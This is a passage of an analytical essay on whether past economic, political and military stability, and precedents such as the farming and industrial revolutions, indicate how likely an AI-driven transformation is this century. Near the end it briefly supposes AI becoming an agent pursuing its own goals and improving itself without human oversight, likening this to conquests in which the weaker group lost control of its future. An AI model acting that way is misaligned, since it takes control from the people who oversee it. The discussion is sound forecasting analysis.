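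This would slow the few laboratories that can move quickly even when ordinary adoption is slow. But it is hard to measure how far a model exceeds human ability. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a version of the text-prediction measure in Kaplan's article. Kaplan replied for Anthropic that companies could easily game it, that it misses much of what makes a model capable, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, but offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. Even with a better measure, an agreement among some companies would leave the others free to overtake them, as French and German carmakers overtook the British.

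## Does present stability give reason to expect more of it?

Present stability is a good reason to expect the next few years to resemble the last few, but a weak reason to expect stability throughout the next century. Growth in the richest countries has been steady for about 150 years, democracy has been common for less time, and there has been no world war since 1945. These periods are short compared with the history of farming societies. Forecasters who expected little change have recently been right about the economy but badly wrong about AI.

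### A century and a half of steady growth

The United States provides the best evidence for continuity. Output per person there has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to Basil Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts* (November 2026). Someone in 1876 who knew that growth rate could have predicted the roughly twentyfold rise in income since then fairly well, without foreseeing cars, computers or the web. The Great Depression cut output per person by more than a quarter, but output had returned to its earlier path by the early 1940s.

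On this evidence, growth stays at 2% only if revolutionary technologies keep arriving. The gains from electricity arrived as those from steam were running out, and computers followed. AI might be the next of these technologies and only maintain that rate.

Predictions of upheaval also have a poor record. Heinz von Foerster's date for an infinite population, 13 November 2026, has just passed. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, judged that only one of five famous AI predictions it could settle by September had come true: that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by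 2025. However, the five were picked for being attention-grabbing, so they are not a fair sample. One of the four misses, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, looks more premature than wrong, since Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code in 2026.

The American growth record is also weaker evidence of future stability than it looks. People study the United States because it became the leading economy, and nobody knew in 1876 that it would. Halperin points out that Argentina was one of the world's richest countries in 1900 and then stagnated. Even in the United States, output per person has grown by only about 1.4% a year since 2000. Growth in population and in the number of researchers is also slowing, so there is reason to doubt another 150 years of 2% growth even without dramatic effects from AI.

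### How long could 2% growth last?

Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that growth at today's rate has to end at some point. An economy growing by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. In 8,200 years it would double about 234 times, reaching 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size.

To estimate the number of atoms in our galaxy, he takes a high estimate of its mass, 4.5 trillion times the mass of the sun, and divides it by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest atom. That gives about 5 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. People could not get beyond the galaxy in 8,200 years without travelling faster than light. So by then, each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

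The result hardly depends on the exact number of atoms. If the galaxy had a million times as many, growth of 2% a year could continue for only about 700 years more. Faster growth would hit the limit much sooner. An economy that doubled every year could keep growing at that rate for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for at most about 20.

Karnofsky also cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would rise about tenfold every century. It would equal the sun's whole output within 1,400 years and that of every star in the galaxy about 1,100 years later. Since nobody could reach most of those stars in 2,500 years, energy use would reach its limit sooner.

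The obvious objection is that output measures what people will pay for, which need not depend on how much matter they use. Email replaced most letters while using less paper and fuel, and a better algorithm can be worth billions without using any more matter. People could keep rearranging the same matter in more valuable ways, and there are too many possible arrangements for them ever to run out of new ones to try.

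But a large number of possible arrangements does not guarantee much value. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders and still costs a few dollars. Software also needs physical machines to store and run it.

One argument for a limit on value starts from the risks people accept. Most people would probably accept a one-in-a-million chance of dying to avoid paying $1,000, which means they value their lives at less than $1 billion. Suppose also that nobody would accept a near-certainty of killing all ten billion people for a one-in-a-million chance of anything, however wonderful. Then nothing can be worth more to one person than a million times ten billion lives, or 10²⁵ dollars. Income per person is now about $16,000, and if it grew at 2% a year, it would reach that limit in about 2,400 years.

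This argument is weakened by the fact that richer people would pay more to avoid the same risk, so the limit would rise with incomes. The meaning of "output" is also unclear over such a long time, since people might no longer buy anything that they buy today. The objection therefore succeeds against a strict limit based on atoms, but it doesn't make 8,000 more years of 2% growth likely. People would have to keep finding improvements of the same proportional size long after using up the easy ones.

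A limit thousands of years away is very weak evidence about this century. If growth at today's rate had to end within 82 centuries and was equally likely to end in any of them, the chance that it would end in this one would be about 1.2%. Karnofsky concludes from this limit only that this century will probably be one of the roughly 80 fastest-growing ever. His argument that something dramatic could happen soon also relies on the past acceleration of growth and the possibility that AI could continue it.

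He describes three ways steady growth might end. It could fade into stagnation, accelerate until it reached physical limits, or stop because of a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. The calculation cannot show which is most likely, because it is consistent with both a slow decline over a thousand years and explosive growth in 2040.

### Which past is the right guide?

Halperin compares the last 150 years of steady growth with the last million years, over which the time the world economy takes to double has fallen from about 100,000 years to about 35. Someone who starts from the recent record will expect growth to stay at 2%, while someone who starts from the longer one will expect it to speed up again. Halperin thinks growth forecasts depend mainly on this choice, but does not say which starting point is better.

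The first record is output per person in one rich country, while the second is total world output, which also reflects population. World output has recently been doubling in much less than 35 years because poorer countries have been catching up and the population has been growing.

Past stability is better evidence about the near future than about the distant future. The American record of fairly steady growth spans fifteen decades, so it is good evidence about the next decade, but it covers too few centuries to tell us much about how often a century brings a change in the growth rate. Over the last three hundred years, the growth rate has not been stable. By Halperin's figures, growth in output per person rose from 0.01% a year to 0.1% around 1750, to 1% around 1870 and later to 2%.

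Knowing why growth has been steady would help more than choosing a starting point. If growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer brought extra workers and researchers, the recent record applies only while that remains true. In that case, the last 150 years would be a fairly good guide unless AI could replace workers and researchers, which would make those years a much worse one.

### Is democracy a passing phase?

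*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) applies similar reasoning to politics. For most of the five thousand years since states first appeared, nearly all were dictatorships. States where most people could vote and elections really decided who governed became common only in the last two hundred years.

Two centuries is not long for a social trend. Some ancient Greek cities were close to democratic for about that long before the trend reversed. Witch-hunting in Europe took off in the early sixteenth century, killed tens of thousands of people or more, and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. Some trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted much longer. Garfinkel estimated that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, there is about an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than today.

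That number is hard to justify from the examples. One reader pointed out that "trends often reverse" could be true even if only 5% of trends reversed, and that nobody had counted. Garfinkel agreed that a database of past trends would help. Faster change in modern times also makes the comparison harder, because surviving two modern centuries may be more impressive than surviving two ancient ones. But if the next few centuries are equally turbulent, democracy will have to survive those too.

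Democracy's earlier history is also less bleak than a count of states suggests. In *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (Democracy Paradox, 2021), the political scientist David Stasavage says that forms of early democracy emerged independently in many societies, including that of the Huron people of North America. If so, democracy is something people have repeatedly chosen rather than a recent oddity. Unfortunately, Stasavage also found that many of these early democracies died out as societies grew and rulers got better at monitoring what people produced. AI could make such monitoring much easier.

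The more worrying part of Garfinkel's argument draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who explain democracy by what the rich stand to lose. When wealth consisted of land, the poor could demand a share of it, so landowners resisted giving them votes. Factories are harder to divide, and their owners can threaten to build elsewhere, so industrialists had less to fear from voters. Refusing reform also became riskier, because workers in cities could strike and governments needed ordinary men as soldiers.

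Automation could reverse both effects. Strikes and protests would lose most of their force, as in gradual disempowerment. A large population living on welfare payments might demand more redistribution, and the owners of the machines would gain nothing from paying for it. Garfinkel suggests that democracy may flourish only in the period between industrialisation and full automation, though he admits theories like this are hard to confirm.

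Evidence from the last hundred years is more reassuring. *Why Democracies Survive* finds that from 1920 to 2019, rich democracies were sturdier than people fear, and democracies in decline more often survived than broke down. *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) estimates that the risk of breakdown in the United States is extremely low, far lower than in any democracy that has failed.

Both findings rely heavily on the link between wealth and democracy, and nobody is sure why that link exists. If comfortable people don't support dictators, then greater wealth from AI should protect democracy. If democracy survives in rich countries because their wealth depends on the cooperation of millions of workers, AI could make those countries richer while ending that dependence, and the same statistics could stop applying. Low risk estimates can also miss sudden change. The East German government, for example,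 appeared stable before 1989.

### Has war become less likely?

In 2011 the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that violence had declined over the long run. The decades since the Second World War seemed to fit this trend, because no war had matched its scale. *Apparent decline of war*, a news item from the same year, reports that annual battle deaths had fallen by more than 90% since the late 1940s.

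People have drawn hopeful conclusions from a long peace before. *Forecasting* (2020) quotes an 1857 passage in which the historian Henry Thomas Buckle noted that Britain had been at peace for nearly forty years before the Crimean War, which he considered unparalleled. He wrote that wars were clearly becoming less frequent, but the First World War began 57 years later.

Trends in war are hard to detect because a few wars kill far more people than all the rest. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this with a hypothetical in which Americans' heights vary in the same way, with the average unchanged. About 180 million people would be 17 cm tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring them one by one could go a very long time without meeting a giant and wrongly conclude that giants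 had disappeared.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the last two thousand years. Those that killed at least 5 million people came an average of 93 years apart. If such wars arrive at random at that rate, a sixty-year period has about a 52% chance of containing none, so sixty years without one is weak evidence that the rate has changed.

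The 93-year average gap may make the recent peace look more ordinary than it is. It covers centuries when the world had only a few hundred million people and historians recorded fewer wars. When Cirillo and Taleb adjust death tolls to today's population, the average gap falls to 35 years. They claim only that we can't tell from the data whether the risk of war has fallen, not that the risk is constant.

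Clauset also estimates how long the peace would have to last before it counted as a trend. The study uses 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and counts the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large.

| Period | Large wars | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the period above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

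Large wars were half as frequent after 1940 as before. To see whether chance could explain this, Clauset kept the year in which each war began but gave it a size drawn at random from the sizes of all 95 wars. Repeating this many times produced alternative histories in which the risk of a large war never changed. About 62% of them contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars.

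That test makes it easier to attribute the quiet period to chance, because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. People had reasons to expect a change after 1945 in particular, including nuclear weapons and the United Nations. At the average rate for the whole record, 64 years should contain about 8.4 large wars, and the chance of five or fewer in one chosen period of that length is about 16%. This is lower than that test's 62%, but it is still not strong evidence of a change.

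Clauset then extended the simulations beyond 2003, adding a new war every 1.91 years on average, as in the past. The peace would count as a trend once 95% of the simulated histories contained more large wars than the real one. If large wars in the real world continue to come every 12.8 years, reaching that threshold would take about another hundred years. Even if no large war had followed 2003, reaching it would take only a few decades less. If the risk has in fact stayed constant, the chance of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is about 43% per century.

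Other statisticians have found signs of a change in similar data. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used wars of every size and found that 1950 was the most likely date for a change for the better. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds some evidence of a decline from 1947. But *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) cites an earlier test that pointed to 1965, and the University of York describes an analysis that found improvements in the 1830s and over about the last thirty years. If the risk of war had fallen sharply at one time, these methods should agree more closely on the date.

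Pinker thinks critics have misread his book. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, he replies to Taleb that its chapter on major war begins with 21 pages about how historians read too much into trends. The disagreement is partly about whether to count total deaths or deaths per person. Deaths per person better measure the danger to an average individual, and they have fallen partly because the world's population has grown so much. Clauset uses total deaths because there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to world population.

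Recent events have made the peace look less secure. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counts eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records began in 1946. A conflict needs only 25 deaths in a year to be counted, so these are not all large wars. But the war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025 alone, more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war. NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) reports that the researchers think the figures support the view that the American-led world order is ending, though one cautioned that the data can't tie the increase to particular American policies.

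Eighty years without a third world war could reflect a real improvement or luck. Governments that assumed the improvement was permanent would have little reason to maintain the alliances and trade that may have caused it.

### Would forecasters see a change coming?

The classical economists lived through the start of the Industrial Revolution and mostly expected growth to end. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a country could eventually become as rich as its land, climate and position allowed, and would then stop growing. David Ricardo explained in 1817 how this might happen. As population grew, farmers would have to use worse land, so food would cost more. Employers would have to pay higher wages just to keep workers alive, profits would fall, and in the end nobody would invest. Ricardo knew that better machines and farming methods could delay this, but he did not foresee that they would keep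 doing so.

In 1848 John Stuart Mill still thought that rich countries were never far from this "stationary state", and hoped people would learn to enjoy it. By then British output per person was growing by more than 1% a year, faster than ever before. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain could not keep increasing its use of coal and that its rapid progress would therefore end within a century. He was right about coal, since British production peaked in 1913, but the economy kept growing on oil and other energy sources.

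These economists' theories fitted thousands of years of history, in which growth had always run into a shortage of land. They went wrong because the causes of growth were changing as they wrote. A long record can therefore mislead people as badly as a short one, and Karnofsky's argument about atoms could fail as Jevons's did if people find sources of value that nobody has yet imagined.

Forecasters of AI have recently made a similar mistake, according to Todd, who scored predictions against 18 months of progress in October 2026. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen. Some of the results are:

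| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
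| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the first two were higher than most people's and still far too low. The biggest miss was on famous unsolved maths problems. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven with a million-dollar reward). OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

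"Almost everyone" is an exaggeration. Epoch AI examined a separate survey about 2025 and found that the median forecasts were mostly close to the results. Respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of that year, and the result was 40.7%. They expected more for 2025 than Todd did for 2026. Eighteen months is also a short test, and the misses are not independent, because progress was fast on many measures at once.

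Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on output or employment by now. Politics has been harder to predict. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's detailed 2021 prediction, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and finds that its technical forecasts held up while most of its political and cultural ones did not.

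Todd attributes the misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the 2024 speed-up in AI progress would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. Assuming that the latest trend would continue would have produced better forecasts. Expecting AI to keep improving at its recent rate also meant expecting continuity, even though it sounded like a prediction of upheaval.

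People who expect stability need to say whether they mean steady economic growth or steady progress in AI, because the two may not both continue. Growth of 2% a year has been compatible with steady progress in AI so far because AI still does only a small part of the world's work. If AI keeps improving at its present rate, it will eventually be able to do most research and office work. Growth could then stay at 2% only if slow tasks, regulation or something else held the economy back.

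## How much can so few precedents show?

The farming and industrial revolutions show that civilisation can change completely, but two cases are too few to establish how likely another such change is. Estimates based on them range from 0.1% to about 40% for the next hundred years, depending on how one counts the opportunities for such a change.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to estimate the chance of an event from very few cases. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, state it simply. If an event has happened S times in T trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

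(S + 1) ÷ (T + 2)

The added numbers represent one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. They keep the estimate above 0% for things that have never happened and below 100% for things that always have. Laplace's example was the sunrise. Someone who has seen the sun rise three times, and knows nothing else about it, should put the chance of a fourth sunrise at 4/5.

If each century is a trial and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are the two successes, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another such transformation in the next century at (successes + 1)/(trials + 2). The last 10,000 years contain 100 trials, which gives 3/102, or about 3%. Starting the count at the origin of our species, about 300,000 years ago, gives 3/3,002, or 0.1%.

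Both starting points have problems. The shorter period begins when farming did, so it was certain to include a success. Sevilla and Erdil recommend leaving out any success used to choose the starting date, which lowers the 3% to 2%. The longer period consists mostly of ice ages, when farming may have been nearly impossible. People in several regions far apart began domesticating plants within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that the climate had been holding them back. If so, those early centuries are poor evidence about modern societies.

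Even the number of successes is disputable. *Phase transitions and AGI* accepts farming as a fairly clear break but suggests that the Industrial Revolution may have been the latest part of a continuous acceleration. One success in 100 centuries also gives about 2%.

Another difficulty is that the rule's answer can depend on the length of a trial. In Sevilla and Erdil's example, a region has had no earthquakes for ten years. If a trial is a decade, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 1/3, or 33%. If a trial is a year, it is 10/21, or 48%. The answers differ because the rule starts by assuming that the first trial has a 50% chance of success, and a 50% chance every year is a much higher risk than a 50% chance every decade. Sevilla and Erdil offer a formula that avoids this:

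chance of at least one event in the next t years = 1 − (1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

Here T is the number of years observed. For two revolutions in 10,000 years, the formula still gives about 3% a century, because 100 trials are enough to outweigh the starting assumption. But it only solves the problem of switching between years and decades, and doesn't settle whether to count years at all.

### Counting growth instead of years

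In Hanson's account, world output doubled 8.9 times in the hunting mode and 7.6 times in the farming mode, and it has already doubled more than 9.2 times under industry. If each doubling is a trial, there have been two transitions in about 26 trials, and by Laplace's rule of succession the chance of another in the next doubling is 3/28, or 11%. At the present pace, output doubles about five times in a century, so the chance of a transition within the next century is about 40%.

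| What counts as a trial | Transitions | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| A century, from 300,000 years ago | 2 in 3,000 | 0.1% |
| A century, from 10,000 years ago | 2 in 100 | 3% |
| A doubling of output, from 2 million BC | 2 in about 26 | about 40% |

In *Flexible Law Wins*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson makes the stronger claim that, going by doublings, "we are already overdue for another transition." That doesn't follow from Laplace's rule. The rule treats every doubling as having the same unknown chance of a transition, so a long wait makes the next transition look less likely. Calling a transition overdue assumes that each mode lasts about the same number of doublings. The two completed modes did, but two waits of random length would be at least this similar about 8% of the time. The number of doublings in the hunting mode also depends on a guess about how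 many people were alive two million years ago.

Another option is to count human-years, the total years people have lived. Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* observes that roughly similar numbers of people lived in each era. The population figures that Kremer used give about 720 billion human-years between 10,000 BC and 1750. Extending them to the present gives about 660 billion since then. With more than 8 billion people alive, the industrial era will match the farming era's total in seven or eight years.

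*The next technological revolution could come this century* gets a similar result from dates alone. Our species waited about 2,900 centuries for farming and then about 88 for industry. If the next wait is shorter by the same factor, a new revolution will begin in about 70 years. The farming revolution lasted about 2,000 years and the industrial revolution about 80. If the length shrinks by the same factor again, the next revolution will take about three years. The author concedes that two revolutions are too few to show whether the waits shrink by a constant factor, and that almost any other evidence should outweigh the calculation.

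### Is there a right clock?

There is good reason not to count every century equally. Hanson suggests that the number of chances to discover a new way of producing may rise with the size of the economy. A century with a few million foragers probably offered fewer such chances than one with billions of people and full-time scientists.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows how much difference this makes. If you weight years by economic growth, the nearly 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 are equivalent to only 220 years at the average pace since 1956. They are equivalent to 168 if you weight by population, and 139 if you weight by growth in French output per person, a rough guide to technological progress. Assuming there have been two transformative events, Davidson estimates at most about a 1 in 130 chance of another in a modern year. If that chance stayed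 constant, the chance over a century would be a little over 50%.

Recent history counts against these ways of measuring time by economic growth instead of calendar years. According to a passage quoted by a reader of *Hyperbolic growth*, world output has doubled about four times since 1955, while its growth rate has fallen by almost half. Before then, four doublings had always raised the growth rate. Higher output also no longer leads to more people, which weakens the feedback that justified measuring time by growth. And some things that could delay a transformation, such as elections and drug trials, still depend on calendar time.

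Every choice requires these judgments, because none is free of assumptions. Laplace's rule starts by treating every probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession* notes that this gives probabilities special status over other measures, such as odds, and that an even spread over probabilities is uneven over odds. The assumption can also give absurd results. Davidson calculates that someone applying the rule in 1956, when AI research began, would have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten.

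More elaborate mathematics does not solve this problem. Roodman, who built the most detailed model of long-run growth, commented on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that with data this bad, "fancy math" may give no more insight than "hand-wavy verbal debate". Counting by growth seems more reasonable than counting by centuries since the first humans, but it doesn't justify a precise number such as 40%.

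### The cases people remember

Any list of precedents also depends on what people remember. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) names seven events that came closest to a complete break: writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the exchange of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. Makrehchi concludes that societies eventually absorbed every such shock, so history contains no true "singularity".

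The list includes only precedents that turned out to matter, so it leaves out technologies that people expected to change the world but that didn't. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". To judge that prediction at the time, people would have needed to know how often such promising technologies succeed, and a list of successes can't show that. AI today is in a similar position to nuclear power in 1954, though it already has far more users.

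The people who compile such lists also belong to societies that survived. The consequences of 1492 destroyed the Aztec and Inca states. If some change had destroyed civilisation everywhere, nobody would be left to list it, so the absence of such a case is only weak evidence that AI couldn't destroy civilisation.

The remedy is to count attempts as well as successes. Davidson lists 11 major achievements of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. An optimistic reading of this record gives a field like AI a 50% chance of reaching its central goal within 50 years. Davidson's more conservative estimate, which tries to allow for the missing failures, is 25% within 100 years. As a check, Davidson considers about ten transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. If each had a high chance of success, the world would be transformed every few years, which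 doesn't happen.

The best data Davidson found are on mathematics. AI Impacts had collected notable conjectures without selecting them for difficulty, and an unsolved one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Davidson considered this the least relevant of the comparisons, because proving a theorem is very different from building an AI system. The figure is also outdated now. AI solved hundreds of open problems within a few months in 2026, which shows that even a carefully measured frequency can stop applying once its causes change.

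### What kind of thing is AI?

People who agree on all the dates can still disagree about which precedents apply. If AI is another general-purpose technology, it has many precedents. Ayres counted about one technological transformation every fifty years, so another this century would be unremarkable. If AI follows these precedents, people will adopt it gradually over decades, and economic growth will stay near its present rate. Makrehchi places AI after personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, and expects the same pattern, in which costs fall and almost everyone uses the technology, but a few companies produce most of it.

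If AI is a new way of producing, its only precedents are farming and industry. Hanson takes this view in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* and expects machine intelligence to bring a more dramatic break than either. On this comparison, growth could become a hundred times faster. Hanson estimates that earlier transitions took about a quarter of the time the old economy took to double. That was more than two centuries for farming societies, but it would be about five years today. He thinks the places that gained most might be those able to change their laws fast enough.

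Makrehchi describes a possible future in which AI systems plan, act and coordinate by themselves. If AI is a new kind of agent, the relevant precedents are encounters between groups rather than new technologies. The nearest might be the Spanish conquest of Mexico, or the arrival of modern humans in Europe, where the Neanderthals died out within a few thousand years. These cases are little help in predicting growth rates, but they suggest that the less capable group can lose control of its future whether or not the economy grows.

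We can't tell from history which comparison is right, because that depends on what AI can do. AI is already a general-purpose technology. It would become a new way of producing if it could replace most workers and researchers, and a new kind of agent if it pursued its own goals, and either change could happen without the other.

Makrehchi suggests some signs that AI is breaking with the past: simple trends stop predicting its progress, it improves itself without human oversight, computing power stops limiting it, and it overwhelms jobs and laws within months. None of these has clearly happened. AI does a growing share of research at Anthropic, but people still supervise it. Some of these signs would appear only once the change was under way.

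### Do comparisons hide what is new?

The historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks people often use precedents to console themselves. When they are uncertain, they turn to a familiar story whose ending they already know. Calling a movement fascist recalls an enemy that lost, and calling AI a new arms race recalls one that governments managed. Tooze notes that people talk more readily about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, than about Hiroshima. Tooze thinks the greater danger is that people miss what has no precedent.

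AI development is often compared to the Manhattan Project. According to Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, the US Department of Energy called in June 2025 for a new Manhattan Project to win the AI race. Tooze replies that the two differ in their political economy, because a government paid for the bomb, whereas investors hoping for enormous profits are paying for AI. He also cites Esteban Actis's observation that stopping the bomb project in 1942 would hardly have affected the American economy, while stopping the AI boom in 2026 would crash it.

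Tooze is right that a comparison can hide important differences, but not all comparisons are comforting. The Common Dreams article treats the Manhattan Project as a warning, and Kokotajlo's comparison with Cortés is alarming. Refusing to make comparisons may not help, because someone who avoids naming a precedent may still be relying on one that nobody has examined. An outline of historical methods from NASA notes that people usually apply history to decisions without realising it.

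### Listing likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught at Harvard, developed a method for examining precedents openly in their book *Thinking in Time* (1986). Harvard Business Review's *Harvard Business Essentials, Decision Making* (2005) summarises it as five questions: what do we know about the present situation, what is unclear, what are we presuming, how is the situation like past events, and how does it differ from them? *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) adds working out what each likeness and difference implies, and doing this for several precedents.

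One of Neustadt and May's examples is Harry Truman's decision to send troops to South Korea in June 1950. According to The New York Review of Books, they supported the decision but thought Truman was prone to false analogies. Truman was thinking of the 1930s, when democracies failed to stop Japan, Italy and Germany. That comparison gave him a reason to repel the invasion, but it didn't help him decide whether to continue into North Korea. China entered the war after his forces did so.

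Applied to AI and the Manhattan Project, the method might produce a list like this:

| | Manhattan Project | AI | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness: speed | Few physicists expected a bomb until shortly before it existed | Most forecasters expected slower progress | Expert doubt is weak evidence of safety |
| Likeness: rivalry | Fear of Germany | Fear of rival companies and countries | People may take risks to avoid coming second |
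| Difference: control | One government, in secret | Several competing companies | No single decision could stop it |
| Difference: materials | Scarce uranium and plutonium | Scarce chips for training, but finished models are easy to copy | Limits may work better before training than after release |
| Difference: arrival | One test in July 1945 | Frequent releases, each somewhat better | There may be no obvious moment to act |

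The question about presumptions may be the most useful. The Diff's *Longreads open thread*, summarising a history by Brian Potter, says the Manhattan Project moved fast at first because of a race with Germany, and later because its leaders wanted the bomb for the war against Japan and did not want to waste the money already spent. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was not close to a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but the project continued. People who justify fast AI development by pointing to a rival should therefore say what they would do if the rival fell behind or agreed to slow down.

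The list also shows that Tooze and the method are less opposed than they seem. Tooze's point about investors is the kind of difference that Neustadt and May wanted people to write down. But the method can't reveal a difference that nobody has thought of.

### How much other evidence would it take?

The two revolutions show that such changes can happen, but they are consistent with either a low or a high chance of another this century.

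The choice of clock still matters, because it changes the starting probability and therefore how strong the evidence about AI needs to be. Suppose someone starts with a 0.1% chance of a transformation this century. To reach 50%, they would need evidence about 1,000 times as likely to appear if a transformation was coming as if it wasn't. Starting from 3%, the evidence would need to be about 32 times as likely, and from 40%, only 1.5 times.

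In 2021 Davidson used precedents to estimate an 8% chance that, by 2036, AI would be able to do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. He deliberately ignored how capable AI already was and how fast it was improving. The AI Futures Project, which does consider those things, puts the chance far higher. It may be wrong, but we would find that out by examining its evidence about AI, not by studying farming or steam engines further.
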